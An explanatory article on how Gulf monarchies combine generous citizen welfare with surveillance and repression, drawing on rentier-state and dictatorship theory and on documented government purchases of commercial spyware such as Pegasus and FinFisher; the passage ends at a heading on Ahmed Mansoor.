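# Surveillance and repression alongside generous welfare in the Gulf states

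## The Gulf monarchies, their welfare systems and their security services

The Gulf states are the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Their governments support citizens from birth to old age, with free schools and hospitals, public-sector jobs, help with housing, and cheap power and water. The same governments watch what citizens write online and imprison some of them for it. On 10 November 2026, the Saudi government paid 3 billion riyals (about $800 million) as one month's instalment of a single cash programme. That year, the country fell fourteen places in Reporters Without Borders' press-freedom index, to 176th of 180, according to State Media Monitor's *Saudi Arabia*. One reason was the execution of the journalist Turki al-Jasser in 2025.

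Gulf rulers fund both welfare and policing, although each might be expected to make the other unnecessary. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political freedom, assessed events of 2025 in its report *Saudi Arabia*. The report lists oil-funded public spending, pervasive surveillance and the criminalisation of dissent among the means by which the government keeps power. This leaves the question of whether the spending replaces coercion, strengthens it or merely exists beside it.

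### Six ruling families

In each state, the ruler comes from one family, whose members customarily run the ministries that control the military and security forces. The UAE is a partial exception because it is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family, but its president has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate. Citizens cannot vote the ruler out in any of these states. The table lists each state's form of rule alongside its 2024 population figures from *GCC*, a compilation of national statistics by the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme (GLMM).

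| State | Ruling family | Elected national body | Population | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Al Saud | None; the king appoints a consultative council | 35.3 million | 55.6% |
| UAE | Al Nahyan (Abu Dhabi) and six others | Half of an advisory council, chosen by voters whom the rulers select | 11.3 million | Not published |
| Oman | Al Said | A lower house with limited powers | 5.2 million | 56.8% |
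| Kuwait | Al Sabah | A parliament, which the emir suspended in May 2024 for up to four years | 4.9 million | 32.1% |
| Qatar | Al Thani | None; a 2024 referendum ended elections after a single vote in 2021 | 3.1 million | Not published |
| Bahrain | Al Khalifa | A lower house, from which the main opposition groups are barred | 1.6 million | 46.6% |

Saudi Arabia is at the closed end of this range. Freedom House gave it 1 point out of 40 for political rights, for safeguards against official corruption, and none for elections, parties or opposition. Kuwait was at the other end for decades. Its parliament could question ministers and force them out, and in January 2006 it voted an ailing emir out of office nine days after his accession. But it did so at the cabinet's request, and another member of the Al Sabah family took the throne. Although it was the strongest legislature in the Gulf, the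 parliament never had the power to replace the ruling family.

### What citizens receive

Public jobs are at the centre of the system. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, observed that any citizen of an oil state without a private business could reasonably hope for a government job, and that most who hoped for one got it. In his account, civil servants saw their main duty as being at their desks during working hours, and output was secondary. Government is still the largest employer in the region, according to GCC statistics in Emirates7's *Labour force in GCC countries reaches 31.8 million*.

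In the early 1950s the emir of Kuwait, Abdullah al-Salim, also began buying land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to the market, to pass oil money to people whose support he wanted. Beblawi records that Qatar and the UAE copied the method within a decade or two, while the Saudi kings had been giving land away since the 1920s and 1930s. These favours went first to notables and only later to all citizens, who now receive a housing entitlement, usually a plot with a cheap loan or a subsidised house. They also receive free or nearly free schooling, health care and utilities, which Beblawi rated as adequate and sometimes excellent.

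Saudi Arabia has the best recent figures, because it has been moving from keeping prices low to paying cash. The 108th monthly payment of its main programme, the Citizen Account, in November 2026 covered more than 9.9 million people, a number equal to about half of all Saudi citizens, according to *حساب المواطن يودع 3 مليار ريال مخصص دعم نوفمبر* (2026), a report in the Saudi daily Al Watan. The average family received 1,469 riyals, or roughly $390. The programme pays about $80 a month per beneficiary, which helps a poor household but is far too little to live on. It has paid out more than 296 billion riyals, close to $80 billion, since it began.

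The next change shows how the two forms of support differ. Household electricity rates will rise by up to 16.7% on 1 January 2027, as MEED's *Saudi Arabia raises electricity tariffs* (2026) reported. On the same day a new allowance of 500 riyals a month ($133) begins. According to Alhamawi (2026), in *Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures*, it will go to specified civilian and military employees, to retirees and to people on social security, among others. A low tariff helps whoever uses the power, and helps the heaviest users most. An allowance goes to people on a list, and here the list includes soldiers and civil servants, on whom the government depends. (Alhamawi's article appeared in Arab News, a Saudi newspaper. Given the state of the Saudi press, its report that citizens welcomed the measures is weak evidence of what they thought about the higher bills.)

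Officials present these benefits as a gift. When King Salman extended the Citizen Account program to the end of 2027, Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Orders One-Year Extension of Citizen Account Program* (2026) described the order as reflecting "the sustained attention and care that the leadership provides to citizens". No legislature voted on the money, so legislators could not claim credit for it. The king acted on the recommendation of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister and day-to-day ruler.

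Of the Gulf governments, Qatar can afford the most generous welfare and Bahrain the least. Qatar has one of the world's largest reserves of natural gas and only a few hundred thousand citizens to share the income. It has long given them free water and electricity at home, as well as land, housing loans and well-paid state jobs. Bahrain offers the same kinds of benefits on a smaller budget. Its own oil is nearly gone, and much of its revenue comes from an offshore field that it shares with Saudi Arabia. Bahraini families have waited well over a decade for a government house, and the state charges 10% value-added tax. In 2018, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait promised Bahrain $10 billion to prevent a debt crisis.

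Even Bahrain looks generous compared with the rest of the Arab world. *The Political Economy of the Arab State* (2026), a study of how governments responded to the uprisings that began in 2010, finds that generous welfare has survived in the oil-rich Gulf monarchies. But in middle-income Arab states, early concessions on jobs and spending soon gave way to austerity, debt crises and rising repression.

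### Citizens and migrants

Most of these welfare benefits go only to citizens. Foreigners make up 68% of the population in Kuwait, 53% in Bahrain, and a little under half in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Qatar and the UAE do not publish separate figures for citizens and foreigners. Outside estimates have usually put foreigners at close to nine in ten residents in both countries, but GLMM notes that by March 2026 the sources behind its earlier estimates were no longer available.

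The Migration Policy Institute, a research centre in Washington, traces the line between citizens and foreigners to the time when Gulf governments began distributing some of the oil profits and had to decide who would share them. They decided mostly by descent. New citizens have a claim on the oil income and new migrant workers do not, so the governments have brought in millions of foreign workers and naturalised very few of them.

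Citizens also profit directly from the legal distinction between themselves and foreigners. Under the *kafala*, or sponsorship, system, a foreigner needed a local sponsor to work. Beblawi described sponsors who only lent their names to foreign tradesmen in return for a cut of the takings. During a stock-market boom in Kuwait, the government reserved some shares in new companies for each citizen. People who did not want theirs sold the right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. In Beblawi's phrase, citizenship had become "a pecuniary relation". Saudi Arabia replaced sponsorship with contract-based employment in 2025, according to Freedom House, but reports of unpaid wages continued, some from large state-backed building projects.

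The division between citizens and foreign workers affects coercion as much as welfare. A government can cancel a troublesome foreign worker's residence permit and deport the worker, but it cannot deport a citizen without first revoking their citizenship. It therefore has reason to pay citizens, and has to imprison them if payment fails. Counts of repression need to separate the two groups. Saudi Arabia executed at least 356 people in 2025, up from 170 in 2023, and Freedom House reports that many were foreigners convicted of nonlethal drug offences. The total reflects a brutal justice system but is a poor measure of how the state treats political opponents. At least two of the executions do count as political repression, because the authorities executed the men over protests they had joined as minors.

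### The rentier state

The standard theory of how such governments last began with the economist Hossein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970. Beblawi and the Italian political scientist Giacomo Luciani applied it to the Arab oil states in a 1987 volume, *The Rentier State*. Rent, in the economist's sense, is income from owning something, such as land or an oilfield, as distinct from income earned by work or by taking business risks. Every economy has some. Beblawi set four conditions for calling a state a rentier state:

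- Rent predominates in the economy, which Beblawi admitted is a matter of judgement.
- The rent comes from abroad. This condition is Mahdavy's, and it matters because rent from inside a country needs a productive economy to pay it, while foreign rent can support a country that produces little else.
- Few people generate the income, and the majority only distribute it or spend it. A country that lives on tourism fails this test, since tourism employs large numbers.
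- The government is the main recipient.

The oil states of the 1980s easily met all four criteria. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue and at least 95% of their exports, but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the labour force.

Beblawi concluded from these conditions that citizens who pay virtually no tax are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". Most governments have to tax their people before they can spend, and people who pay tend to want a say. Beblawi illustrated this with the American colonists' slogan about taxation and representation. An oil state's budget, by contrast, is a list of what the government will hand out. Luciani called such a government an allocative state, as opposed to a productive one. The ruler gives people benefits so that they support him, or at least do not oppose him, an exchange political scientists call co-optation.

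When Beblawi wrote that the state's usual role of providing public goods "through coercion" had become blurred in the oil states, he was referring mainly to taxation. Oil revenue lets a ruler do without a tax collector, but the four conditions do not establish whether he can also do without a secret police. Later versions of the theory held that oil money also pays for the police. In a summary of the literature, Clarke (2025), in *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, lists that mechanism alongside two others, that oil money buys off citizens and that oil countries grow rich without acquiring the educated middle class that scholars associate with democracy.

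Two developments have strained the original theory. First, Gulf citizens now pay some tax. Saudi Arabia introduced value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate to 15% in 2020, and no elected parliament followed. Second, uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011 and again in 2019. Clarke points out that large reform movements arose in oil producers too, in Bahrain and Libya in 2011 and in Algeria and Iraq in 2019, so state benefits had not kept those societies quiet. Gulf rulers responded to the 2011 uprisings with very large spending packages, which suggests that they still believed in the exchange. Bahrain is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because it had the least oil money per citizen to hand out. It also has a Sunni ruling family and a largely Shia population, many of whom felt they had never received a fair share.

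### Police, security agencies and courts

The Gulf monarchies organize their security services in similar ways. An interior ministry runs the ordinary police, and a domestic intelligence service handles political cases. In most of the states, the intelligence service answers to the ruler or to someone very close to him. Saudi Arabia shortened that chain of command in 2017, when King Salman moved domestic intelligence and counterterrorism from the interior ministry to a new Presidency of State Security under the prime minister. The king was then prime minister himself; the crown prince has held the post since 2022. The UAE's State Security Department reports to the president, and Qatar and Oman have comparable services. In Kuwait the equivalent body sits inside the interior ministry. Bahrain's king stripped his National Security Agency of the power to arrest people in 2011, after a commission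 of inquiry documented torture, and restored the power in 2017.

Some Gulf states also have special courts. Saudi Arabia set up its Specialized Criminal Court in 2008 to try terrorism suspects, and prosecutors have since brought writers, clerics and social media users before it. For years, the UAE tried state security cases in a chamber of the Federal Supreme Court whose verdicts could not be appealed, until a 2016 law introduced a right of appeal. Bahrain amended its constitution in 2017 to let military courts try civilians.

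Cybercrime police are the newest part of the Gulf security services. They enforce the computer crime laws that all six states passed between 2006 and 2015. These laws cover fraud and hacking, but they also punish speech for offences such as harm to public order or insult to the state, whose limits prosecutors decide. The rules also restrict speech that isn't political. Saudi guidelines of September 2025 ban mockery, the exposure of family disputes and displays of personal wealth on social media. Freedom House also reports that the Saudi authorities released dozens of imprisoned social media users and activists between December 2024 and February 2025, but placed some of them under travel bans and continued to arrest others over peaceful speech through 2025.

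The six states differ in how repressive and how generous they are, and ranking them by one does not give the same order as ranking them by the other. Bahrain has the least to spend and has imprisoned a large part of its opposition. Oman is not much richer per citizen but has been milder. The UAE is among the wealthiest, and in 2013 it put 94 people on trial in a single case after some of them had petitioned for an elected parliament. Kuwait, which could afford to spend nearly as much, let members of parliament insult ministers to their faces for decades, until the emir dissolved parliament in 2024.

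## What it means for generosity to replace coercion or to accompany it

Bahrain has many political prisoners, perhaps because its king cannot afford to pay people off as richer rulers can and relies on prisons instead. Or he may face more opposition than they do, which would fill his prisons however much he paid. Comparing budgets with prisoner counts cannot show which explanation is right, so definitions of "replace" and "accompany" need to hold the strength of the opposition fixed.

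### Definitions

Economists call two goods substitutes when people who get more of one buy less of the other, as with butter and margarine. Complements are goods that work better together, such as printers and ink. The same terms fit a ruler who spends on both welfare and coercion:

- Welfare and coercion are *substitutes* if, with the threat to the ruler unchanged, more of one leads the ruler to use less of the other. It would count as evidence if a government expanded benefits for reasons unrelated to its opponents and then arrested fewer critics, or cut benefits and arrested more.
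- They are *complements* if more of one makes the other more effective or cheaper, so that the ruler uses more of both. A joint rise is not enough to show this. There also has to be some sign of how one helps the other, for instance police who use the register of benefit recipients to find people.
- They are *independent* if a change in one leaves the ruler's use of the other as it was. Benefits would then rise and fall with the oil price while arrests followed something else, such as a struggle over the succession.

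"Threat" here means the opposition that a ruler would face if he neither paid nor punished anyone. If it meant the number of people protesting in the street, a handout that kept people at home would count as a fall in the threat, and the definition would exclude cases in which welfare had replaced policing.

Holding the threat constant matters because a greater threat can increase both welfare and coercion even when they are substitutes. In a cold winter, a household may use more gas heating and more electric heating, although either could replace the other. Someone who saw only the two bills might think that each kind of heating needed the other.

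The best evidence therefore comes from changes in either welfare or repression that have nothing to do with the opposition, such as a subsidy cut that a lender insists on or a housing programme that an ally pays for. Cases where only one thing changes are rare. Saudi Arabia's coming rise in electricity rates coincides with its new allowance, so a change in arrests afterwards could be a result of either.

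The trade-off between generosity and coercion is easy to confuse with the one in *The logic of authoritarian bargains* (Desai and colleagues, 2009), which examines whether citizens of dictatorships give up political influence in exchange for public spending. The two differ because a ruler could close a parliament and raise salaries without changing what his police do.

### A hundred opponents

Suppose a ruler has 100 potential opponents. Ninety of them would settle for 1 unit of benefits each, perhaps a state job or a cheap loan. Each of the other ten would settle only for something that costs the ruler 50 units, perhaps a share of power. Watching and jailing any one of the 100 costs 5 units.

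| Policy | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy everyone | 90 × 1 + 10 × 50 | 590 |
| Jail everyone | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Satisfy the ninety and jail the ten | 90 × 1 + 10 × 5 | 140 |

In a hypothetical country of a hundred people, the ruler either gives each person benefits or imprisons them, whichever costs less. Ninety receive benefits and ten go to prison. Without the benefits, the ruler would jail all hundred, so welfare has replaced coercion for the ninety. But a visitor would see only a contented majority and a steady number of political prisoners, and might wrongly conclude that welfare had no effect on coercion.

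If the ruler has a budget of 1,000 units, the cheapest mix still costs 140, and he can keep the other 860. Satisfying the ten would cost 500 units, while jailing them costs 50. He can afford the extra 450, but he will pay it only if he dislikes jailing people that much. A larger budget alone does not change the cheapest mix, so there is no reason to expect an oil boom to end the jailing.

A larger budget does change what a ruler with less than 140 units spends. If he wants to deal with as many opponents as possible, he spends his first 90 units on benefits, which cost the least per person, and the rest on policing. If his budget rose from 60 to 140, spending on welfare would rise from 60 to 90 and spending on policing from zero to 50. Both would grow with oil income, even though neither had made the other more effective.

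Coercion does change if contentment becomes more expensive. If the ninety came to expect 6 units each, satisfying them would cost 540, and the ruler would do better to jail all hundred for 500. Welfare would fall to zero and the number of prisoners would rise from 10 to 100, even though the opponents were the same. By the definition above, welfare and coercion are substitutes in this country, even though they coexist and a larger budget does not reduce coercion.

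*Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) lists some drawbacks of coercion that the example leaves out: repression can harden the opposition, bring foreign sanctions and strengthen security forces that may then turn on the ruler. These would raise the cost of jailing someone above 5, but it would have to exceed 50 before the ruler preferred to satisfy the ten.

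### How a threat raises both

If the number of opponents doubles and the proportions stay the same, the ruler satisfies 180 people and jails 20. Spending on welfare and on coercion both double, bringing the total to 280, but the relationship between them does not change.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) argues that threats to rulers explain much of the generosity of oil states. It compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that an oil ruler who faces no threat has little reason to share, and starts to do so when an organised movement with mass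 support tries to take over the central government. Separatist movements do not have this effect, because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own state.

Oman went from one situation to the other. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil revenue first arrived, spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 it was openly Marxist and aimed at the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. In 1970, after a second movement attacked the armed forces in the rest of Oman, Said was deposed by his son Qaboos and Qaboos's British backers.

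Within days of taking power, Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. He did not cut the army to pay for them. In 1975, when oil income had soared, the government spent more than 500 million rials, 45% of it on defence and security. That 45% was more than two and a half times the government's total spending in 1973.

To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used worldwide data since 1950. For each country that faced a serious movement against the regime, they built a comparison from countries that did not, weighted to match its earlier trend. In oil-rich states, movements that sought control of the central government raised secondary-school enrolment by about 15 percentage points over the following 15 years. They found no consistent improvement in states without oil or in those facing separatists. The effect came from left-wing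 movements, which demand redistribution. It did not clearly extend to religious or far-right movements, so the study is weaker evidence about rulers whose main organised opponents are Islamists.

This is good evidence that threats drive welfare. Eibl and Hertog also found that physical repression rose after such movements appeared, in countries with and without oil, and they infer that oil rulers use welfare and repression as complements rather than substitutes. That doesn't follow, because the threat had risen, and a ruler who regarded the two as perfect substitutes for each individual would also have increased both, as the ruler with 200 opponents does. Their point that oil relieves rulers of the choice between "guns and butter" concerns the budget, and a ruler who can afford both may still need less of one when he has more of the other.

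The Omani case shows another difficulty in testing these ideas. The left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the benefits continued. Welfare programmes are hard to withdraw, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. When a threat fades, coercion may fall while welfare stays the same, which could make the two look independent of each other.

### Wintrobe's ruler, who cannot tell who is loyal

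A ruler with a hundred opponents can deal with all of them cheaply by buying off the ninety who would accept 1 unit each and jailing the ten who would demand 50, but only if he knows which ten they are. If he doesn't, all hundred could hold out for 50 units, at a total cost of 5,000. He could instead jail everyone for 500, or give everyone 1 unit and leave ten opponents at large. Digital surveillance can identify those ten, and *To Repress or to Co-opt?* argues that it lets dictators replace broad benefits with targeted repression.

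The economist Ronald Wintrobe built a general theory of dictatorship on this lack of knowledge. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, gives a short version of it, which rests on these premises:

1. A dictator wants power, personal consumption or some mixture of the two.
2. People who fear him hide what they think, so he cannot distinguish supporters from flatterers. Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma.
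3. More repression produces more fear and therefore less knowledge, so repression alone cannot keep him safe.
4. He therefore divides his resources, buying the loyalty of some groups and repressing others.
5. He buys loyalty by paying people more than they could get elsewhere, as a firm may pay above the market rate so that its workers have something to lose.

Wintrobe's *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) uses the emperor Nero as its example. Greek cities sent him every available prize for lyre playing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

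Whether a dictator represses more or less as his country grows richer depends on his aims. In Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), a "tinpot" wants only to stay in office as cheaply as possible and enjoy the palaces and Swiss bank accounts, while a "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. Prosperity makes people more loyal to either. The tinpot then has more support than he needs and reduces repression, whereas the totalitarian uses the extra loyalty to repress more. Wintrobe later added the "timocrat", who cares about his people and responds as the tinpot does, and the "tyrant", who has little loyalty to draw on and responds as the totalitarian does. When times are bad, a tinpot should increase repression. The shah of Iran reduced it, which Wintrobe regards as a classic error, according to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of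 his 1998 book.

Loyalty and repression are thus substitutes under a tinpot ruler and closer to complements under a totalitarian one. This distinction is useful for the Gulf only if a ruler's type can be identified without looking at how he responds to money. It would be circular to call a king totalitarian because he jailed more people during an oil boom, and then explain the arrests by his being totalitarian.

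In another review of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan (1999) objected to the idea that rulers can buy loyalty with benefits that everyone enjoys. He argued that someone who gets a new bridge whether or not he supports the politician who built it has no selfish reason to support him. Gulf governments provide a great deal of welfare of this sort. A critic of the king pays the same low price for electricity as an admirer, although officials can reserve promotions in a ministry for people who keep quiet. Caplan did not deny that politicians who bring money to their districts become popular. He thought that people support them to express a feeling, much as they might cheer for a team, rather than to repay them. Universal benefits might then produce gratitude, but a ruler could not rely on them to buy loyalty.

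*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) questions the third premise. In its model, a ruler and an opposition both see a public sign of his popularity, such as the size of a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets the crowd, and an unpopular one gets it more often the more repressive his regime is. Suppose both sides initially put the chance that he is popular at 40%. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would get the crowd only 10% of the time, seeing it raises their estimate to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 87%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler would get it 90% of the time, their estimate rises only to 43%.

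So far this agrees with Wintrobe. But a harsh regime already has its security forces on the payroll, so it can deploy them at little extra cost, and its ruler does so whether or not he needs to. In the model, the ruler most likely to fall has a moderately repressive regime and doubtful popularity, and gambles that the crowd's shouts of support are sincere. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania made that mistake in 1989, when a crowd his own officials had assembled jeered him. He was dead within four days.

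Gehlbach and his co-authors also model a ruler who chooses how repressive to be and can manage information, for example through elections that he partly controls. The two tools were complements when building a repressive apparatus was neither very easy nor very hard, and substitutes when the ruler could choose his level of repression more or less freely. Elections differ from welfare, but the result is a reason not to assume that any two tools are always complements or always substitutes.

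Whether generosity replaces coercion or accompanies it can also depend on which form of coercion one counts. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, studied dictators who bring rivals into parties and legislatures. These rulers learn more about their opponents, so they have less need to restrict everyone's rights. They also have more reason to use violence against individuals, because a rival can build a following inside the system. If welfare worked the same way, a Gulf state could relax its censorship while arresting more people.

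### Oil money and the cost of repression

Wintrobe's theory covers dictatorships in general. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, asked what oil adds and separated mechanisms that earlier writers had combined.

Ross's "rentier effect" is the use of money to keep the public quiet. It begins with low taxes, as in Beblawi's argument. The government can also spend more on patronage, which further weakens the pressure for democracy, and use its wealth to prevent independent groups from forming. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Preventing independent groups from forming can be coercive. Ross also cites Kiren Aziz Chaudhry, who wrote that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s "deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions" and created others to serve their own aims.

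The "repression effect" is the idea that oil wealth lets governments block democracy by spending more on internal security, even if their citizens want it as much as anyone else. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special guard for the president.

Ross described these effects as "largely complementary", meaning that both explanations can be true at once. This is a weaker claim than saying that welfare and coercion are complements. Oil could pay for schools and police in the same year without either making the other work better. His theory is equally consistent with welfare and coercion being independent of each other, with both budgets following the oil price.

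There are reasons to doubt each effect. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no movement for democracy. If Waterbury is right, freedom from tax cannot explain why Gulf citizens lack a vote. The repression effect is open to question because governments also arm for other reasons, including foreign enemies and ethnic conflict. Ross checked whether ethnic tension explained the military spending of oil states and found that it did not, but his measure covered divisions of race, nationality and language, so it would have missed much of the hostility between a Sunni ruling family and a Shia majority.

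DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, assume that leaders want to stay in power and collect as much revenue as they can. They argue that repression reduces tax revenue, because people who see the state abusing their neighbours become less willing to pay taxes, and those it imprisons or kills stop earning. A leader who relies on oil revenue avoids this loss, so he should repress more than one who relies on taxes, given the same opponents and police.

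DeMeritt and Young's reasoning partly fits the Gulf, because imprisoning a Saudi or Emirati critic costs the treasury almost nothing in lost tax. It implies that repression should have become slightly more expensive in Saudi Arabia since the country introduced value-added tax. But they also expect that a leader who does not need taxpayers will neglect public services and pay off the army or some other privileged group instead, which describes Equatorial Guinea better than Qatar. Eibl and Hertog's account of threats can explain why such a ruler would still build hospitals for the public.

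Bove and his co-authors agree that oil wealth increases the repression of ordinary citizens, but they dispute the reason. In their model, people have more to gain from a revolution when the state is richer, so the ruler needs more force to deter them. If oil does raise the threat of revolution in this way, we could not infer how benefits and arrests are related from the fact that both rise during an oil boom.

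The model also includes a clear case in which generosity and coercion complement each other. The ruler pays an elite to support him, and the larger that elite is, the harder it is for the public to organise. Paying the elite therefore makes his soldiers more effective against everyone else. As his wealth grows, he purges fewer of his supporters and spends more on force. The Saudi allowance for soldiers and civil servants could work this way if it made the people who run the state more reliable, but a food subsidy for poor families would not.

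### Benefits that a ruler can take back

So far this section has treated welfare and coercion as separate items in a budget, but sometimes they are the same item. Suppose a state job pays 10,000 riyals a month and the employee could earn 6,000 elsewhere. Dismissal then amounts to a fine of 4,000 riyals a month. If the government raises the salary to 14,000, the fine doubles without the government hiring any more police. Albertus, Fenner and Slater argue in *Coercive Distribution* (2018) that authoritarian governments distribute benefits partly to hold people in "lasting relations of coercive dependence". Wintrobe's comparison with wages leads to the same conclusion. He adds that the threat is stronger in a dictatorship than in a firm, because a person whom the government dismisses has fewer places to go.

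When the state punishes people by withdrawing a benefit, welfare and coercion are complements by definition, since a larger benefit makes the punishment more severe. Someone who deletes a post for fear of losing a job does not appear in arrest counts, and a state that relied on such fears could have few political prisoners. Because coercion includes threats, a fall in arrests is good evidence of less coercion only if other penalties have not grown.

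A government can punish a critic by stopping his salary, refusing him a plot of land or revoking his citizenship, on which most of the other benefits depend. The Gulf states have done this to some of their critics. Low petrol prices are harder to use this way, because a government cannot easily charge one critic more. Saudi Arabia's move from low prices towards cash for named recipients therefore increases the share of welfare that officials could withdraw from individuals, whether or not anyone intended this.

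### Predictions for the Gulf

On any of these readings, welfare and coercion can rise together if the threat rises. The readings differ on what should happen when benefits change but the threat does not. The last row of the table applies the example of the hundred opponents, in which welfare and coercion are substitutes at the level of each individual but both persist in the country.

| Reading | If benefits grow | If benefits shrink | What the Gulf record should contain |
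|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Fewer arrests and threats | More arrests and threats | Among states with equally strong opposition, the richer ones use less coercion |
| Complements | More coercion, or the same effort with more effect | Less coercion, or weaker effect | Rulers pay security staff well and threaten critics with the loss of jobs, benefits or citizenship |
| Independent | No change | No change | Arrests follow events such as successions, whatever happens to the budget |
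| Substitutes for each individual | Fewer arrests only if the new benefits satisfy people whom the ruler would otherwise jail | More arrests only if satisfied people become opponents | Most citizens receive benefits, a small number who want political change go to prison, and higher oil income alone does not free them |

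## Spyware bought from private companies

Gulf governments have bought spyware from private firms to watch their critics. This software secretly takes data from a phone or computer. The operator has to choose whose device to attack, so spyware is a tool of targeted repression. It gives the police a great deal of information about people they already suspect and anyone who writes to them, but it is much less useful for finding the silent opponents who trouble Wintrobe's dictator.

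### How spyware gets into a phone

The older method is to send the target a message with a link, worded to interest that particular person. If the target opens the link, the website uses flaws in the phone's software to install the spyware. A newer method, the "zero-click" attack, exploits something the phone does automatically, such as processing an incoming image. It requires no action from the target, so avoiding suspicious links does not prevent it. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report*, published in 2021, records attacks of this kind from May 2018 onwards. In July 2021, one succeeded against a fully updated iPhone.

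Spyware is expensive because it relies on software flaws that lose their value once the phone's maker learns of them, and taking over an iPhone usually requires several at once. *The Million Dollar Dissident* (Marczak and Scott-Railton, 2016) reports that one dealer bought such a set for $1 million in November 2015. A vendor can spread that cost over many customers, so a government with no skilled hackers of its own can still break into a well-protected phone.

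The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. The English High Court judge Pushpinder Saini (2026), in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, described what it does, partly from a leaked product booklet. Pegasus first copies everything stored on the phone and then sends new data as it arrives. On command, it also records calls, tracks the phone's location, takes photographs and turns on the microphone. Encrypted apps offer little protection, because the spyware works on the phone itself, where the owner reads messages and speaks. The operator can later remove the program remotely and keep the data.

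### How researchers trace an infection

Much of the public evidence comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and especially its researcher Bill Marczak. Tracing an infection to the spyware's manufacturer is the easier part of an investigation. By 2016, Marczak and his colleagues had found 237 servers that answered web requests in the same unusual way. Some had earlier behaved just like machines whose domain names NSO had registered. *The Million Dollar Dissident* reports that the spyware they captured from this network contained the name Pegasus throughout its code.

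Identifying the customer takes more inference. In the two years after that report, Marczak identified 1,091 newer Pegasus servers and sorted them into 36 groups, assuming that each group served one government. He looked at who had received links from each group and which countries' websites the links imitated. He also checked whether internet providers had recently looked up the addresses of the spyware's servers, a sign that an infected phone was on their network.

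He named one group KINGDOM. All six of its publicly known targets had a clear connection with Saudi Arabia, and it was the only group with likely infections inside the country. This is strong evidence that the operator served Saudi interests, but a friendly government could have spied on Saudi dissidents as a favour. The case for attributing spying to a particular government is much stronger when there is separate evidence that it bought the spyware.

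### Who bought what

Some of the older purchases are the best documented because hackers broke into two of the suppliers and published their files. In 2012, the makers of FinFisher, a British-German product, denied selling it to Bahrain and suggested that someone had stolen a demonstration copy. Files that hackers took from the company in 2014 pointed to Bahrain and Qatar as customers. According to 7iber, a Jordanian online magazine, other leaked emails described Bahrain's National Security Agency as still under internal pressure because its use of FinFisher against the opposition had become public.

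Files from the Italian company Hacking Team leaked in 2015. The company had licensed the UAE to monitor more than 1,100 devices, according to ESMT's *The UAE are attacking dissidents and journalist with government spyware*. Invoices in the leak showed a price of more than $634,500, or nearly $580 per device. The company's customer records also listed agencies in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain.

In August 2018 the New York Times reported, based on emails and invoices from lawsuits against NSO, that the UAE had signed a contract with the company by August 2013. A later request for a sixth payment of $3 million implied fees of at least $18 million, and an upgrade cost another $11 million. Saudi Arabia bought NSO's Pegasus spyware in the summer of 2017, after a senior official and an associate of a former intelligence chief had met the company's representatives several times. Saini accepted that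 account. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz put the price at $55 million, well above the range of $3 million to $30 million reported for Pegasus in SiliconANGLE (2025).

Evidence about newer vendors is weaker, because nobody has published their accounts. Internet scans have linked Predator, sold by the Intellexa group of companies, to operators in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Similar scans have linked the Israeli firm Candiru to Saudi Arabia and another Israeli firm, QuaDream, to the UAE. The table leaves out Kuwait because the public evidence there is too limited to classify.

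| State | Purchases that leaked records or a court finding support | Purchases inferred from technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Hacking Team, NSO Group | FinFisher, QuaDream |
| Saudi Arabia | Hacking Team, NSO Group | Intellexa, Candiru |
| Bahrain | FinFisher, Hacking Team | NSO Group |
| Qatar | FinFisher | |
| Oman | Hacking Team | Intellexa |

The governments have mostly denied the allegations. When an international group of newspapers named Gulf states as NSO customers in 2021, the UAE called the reports categorically false and a Saudi official said they were untrue.

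### Ahmed Mansoor

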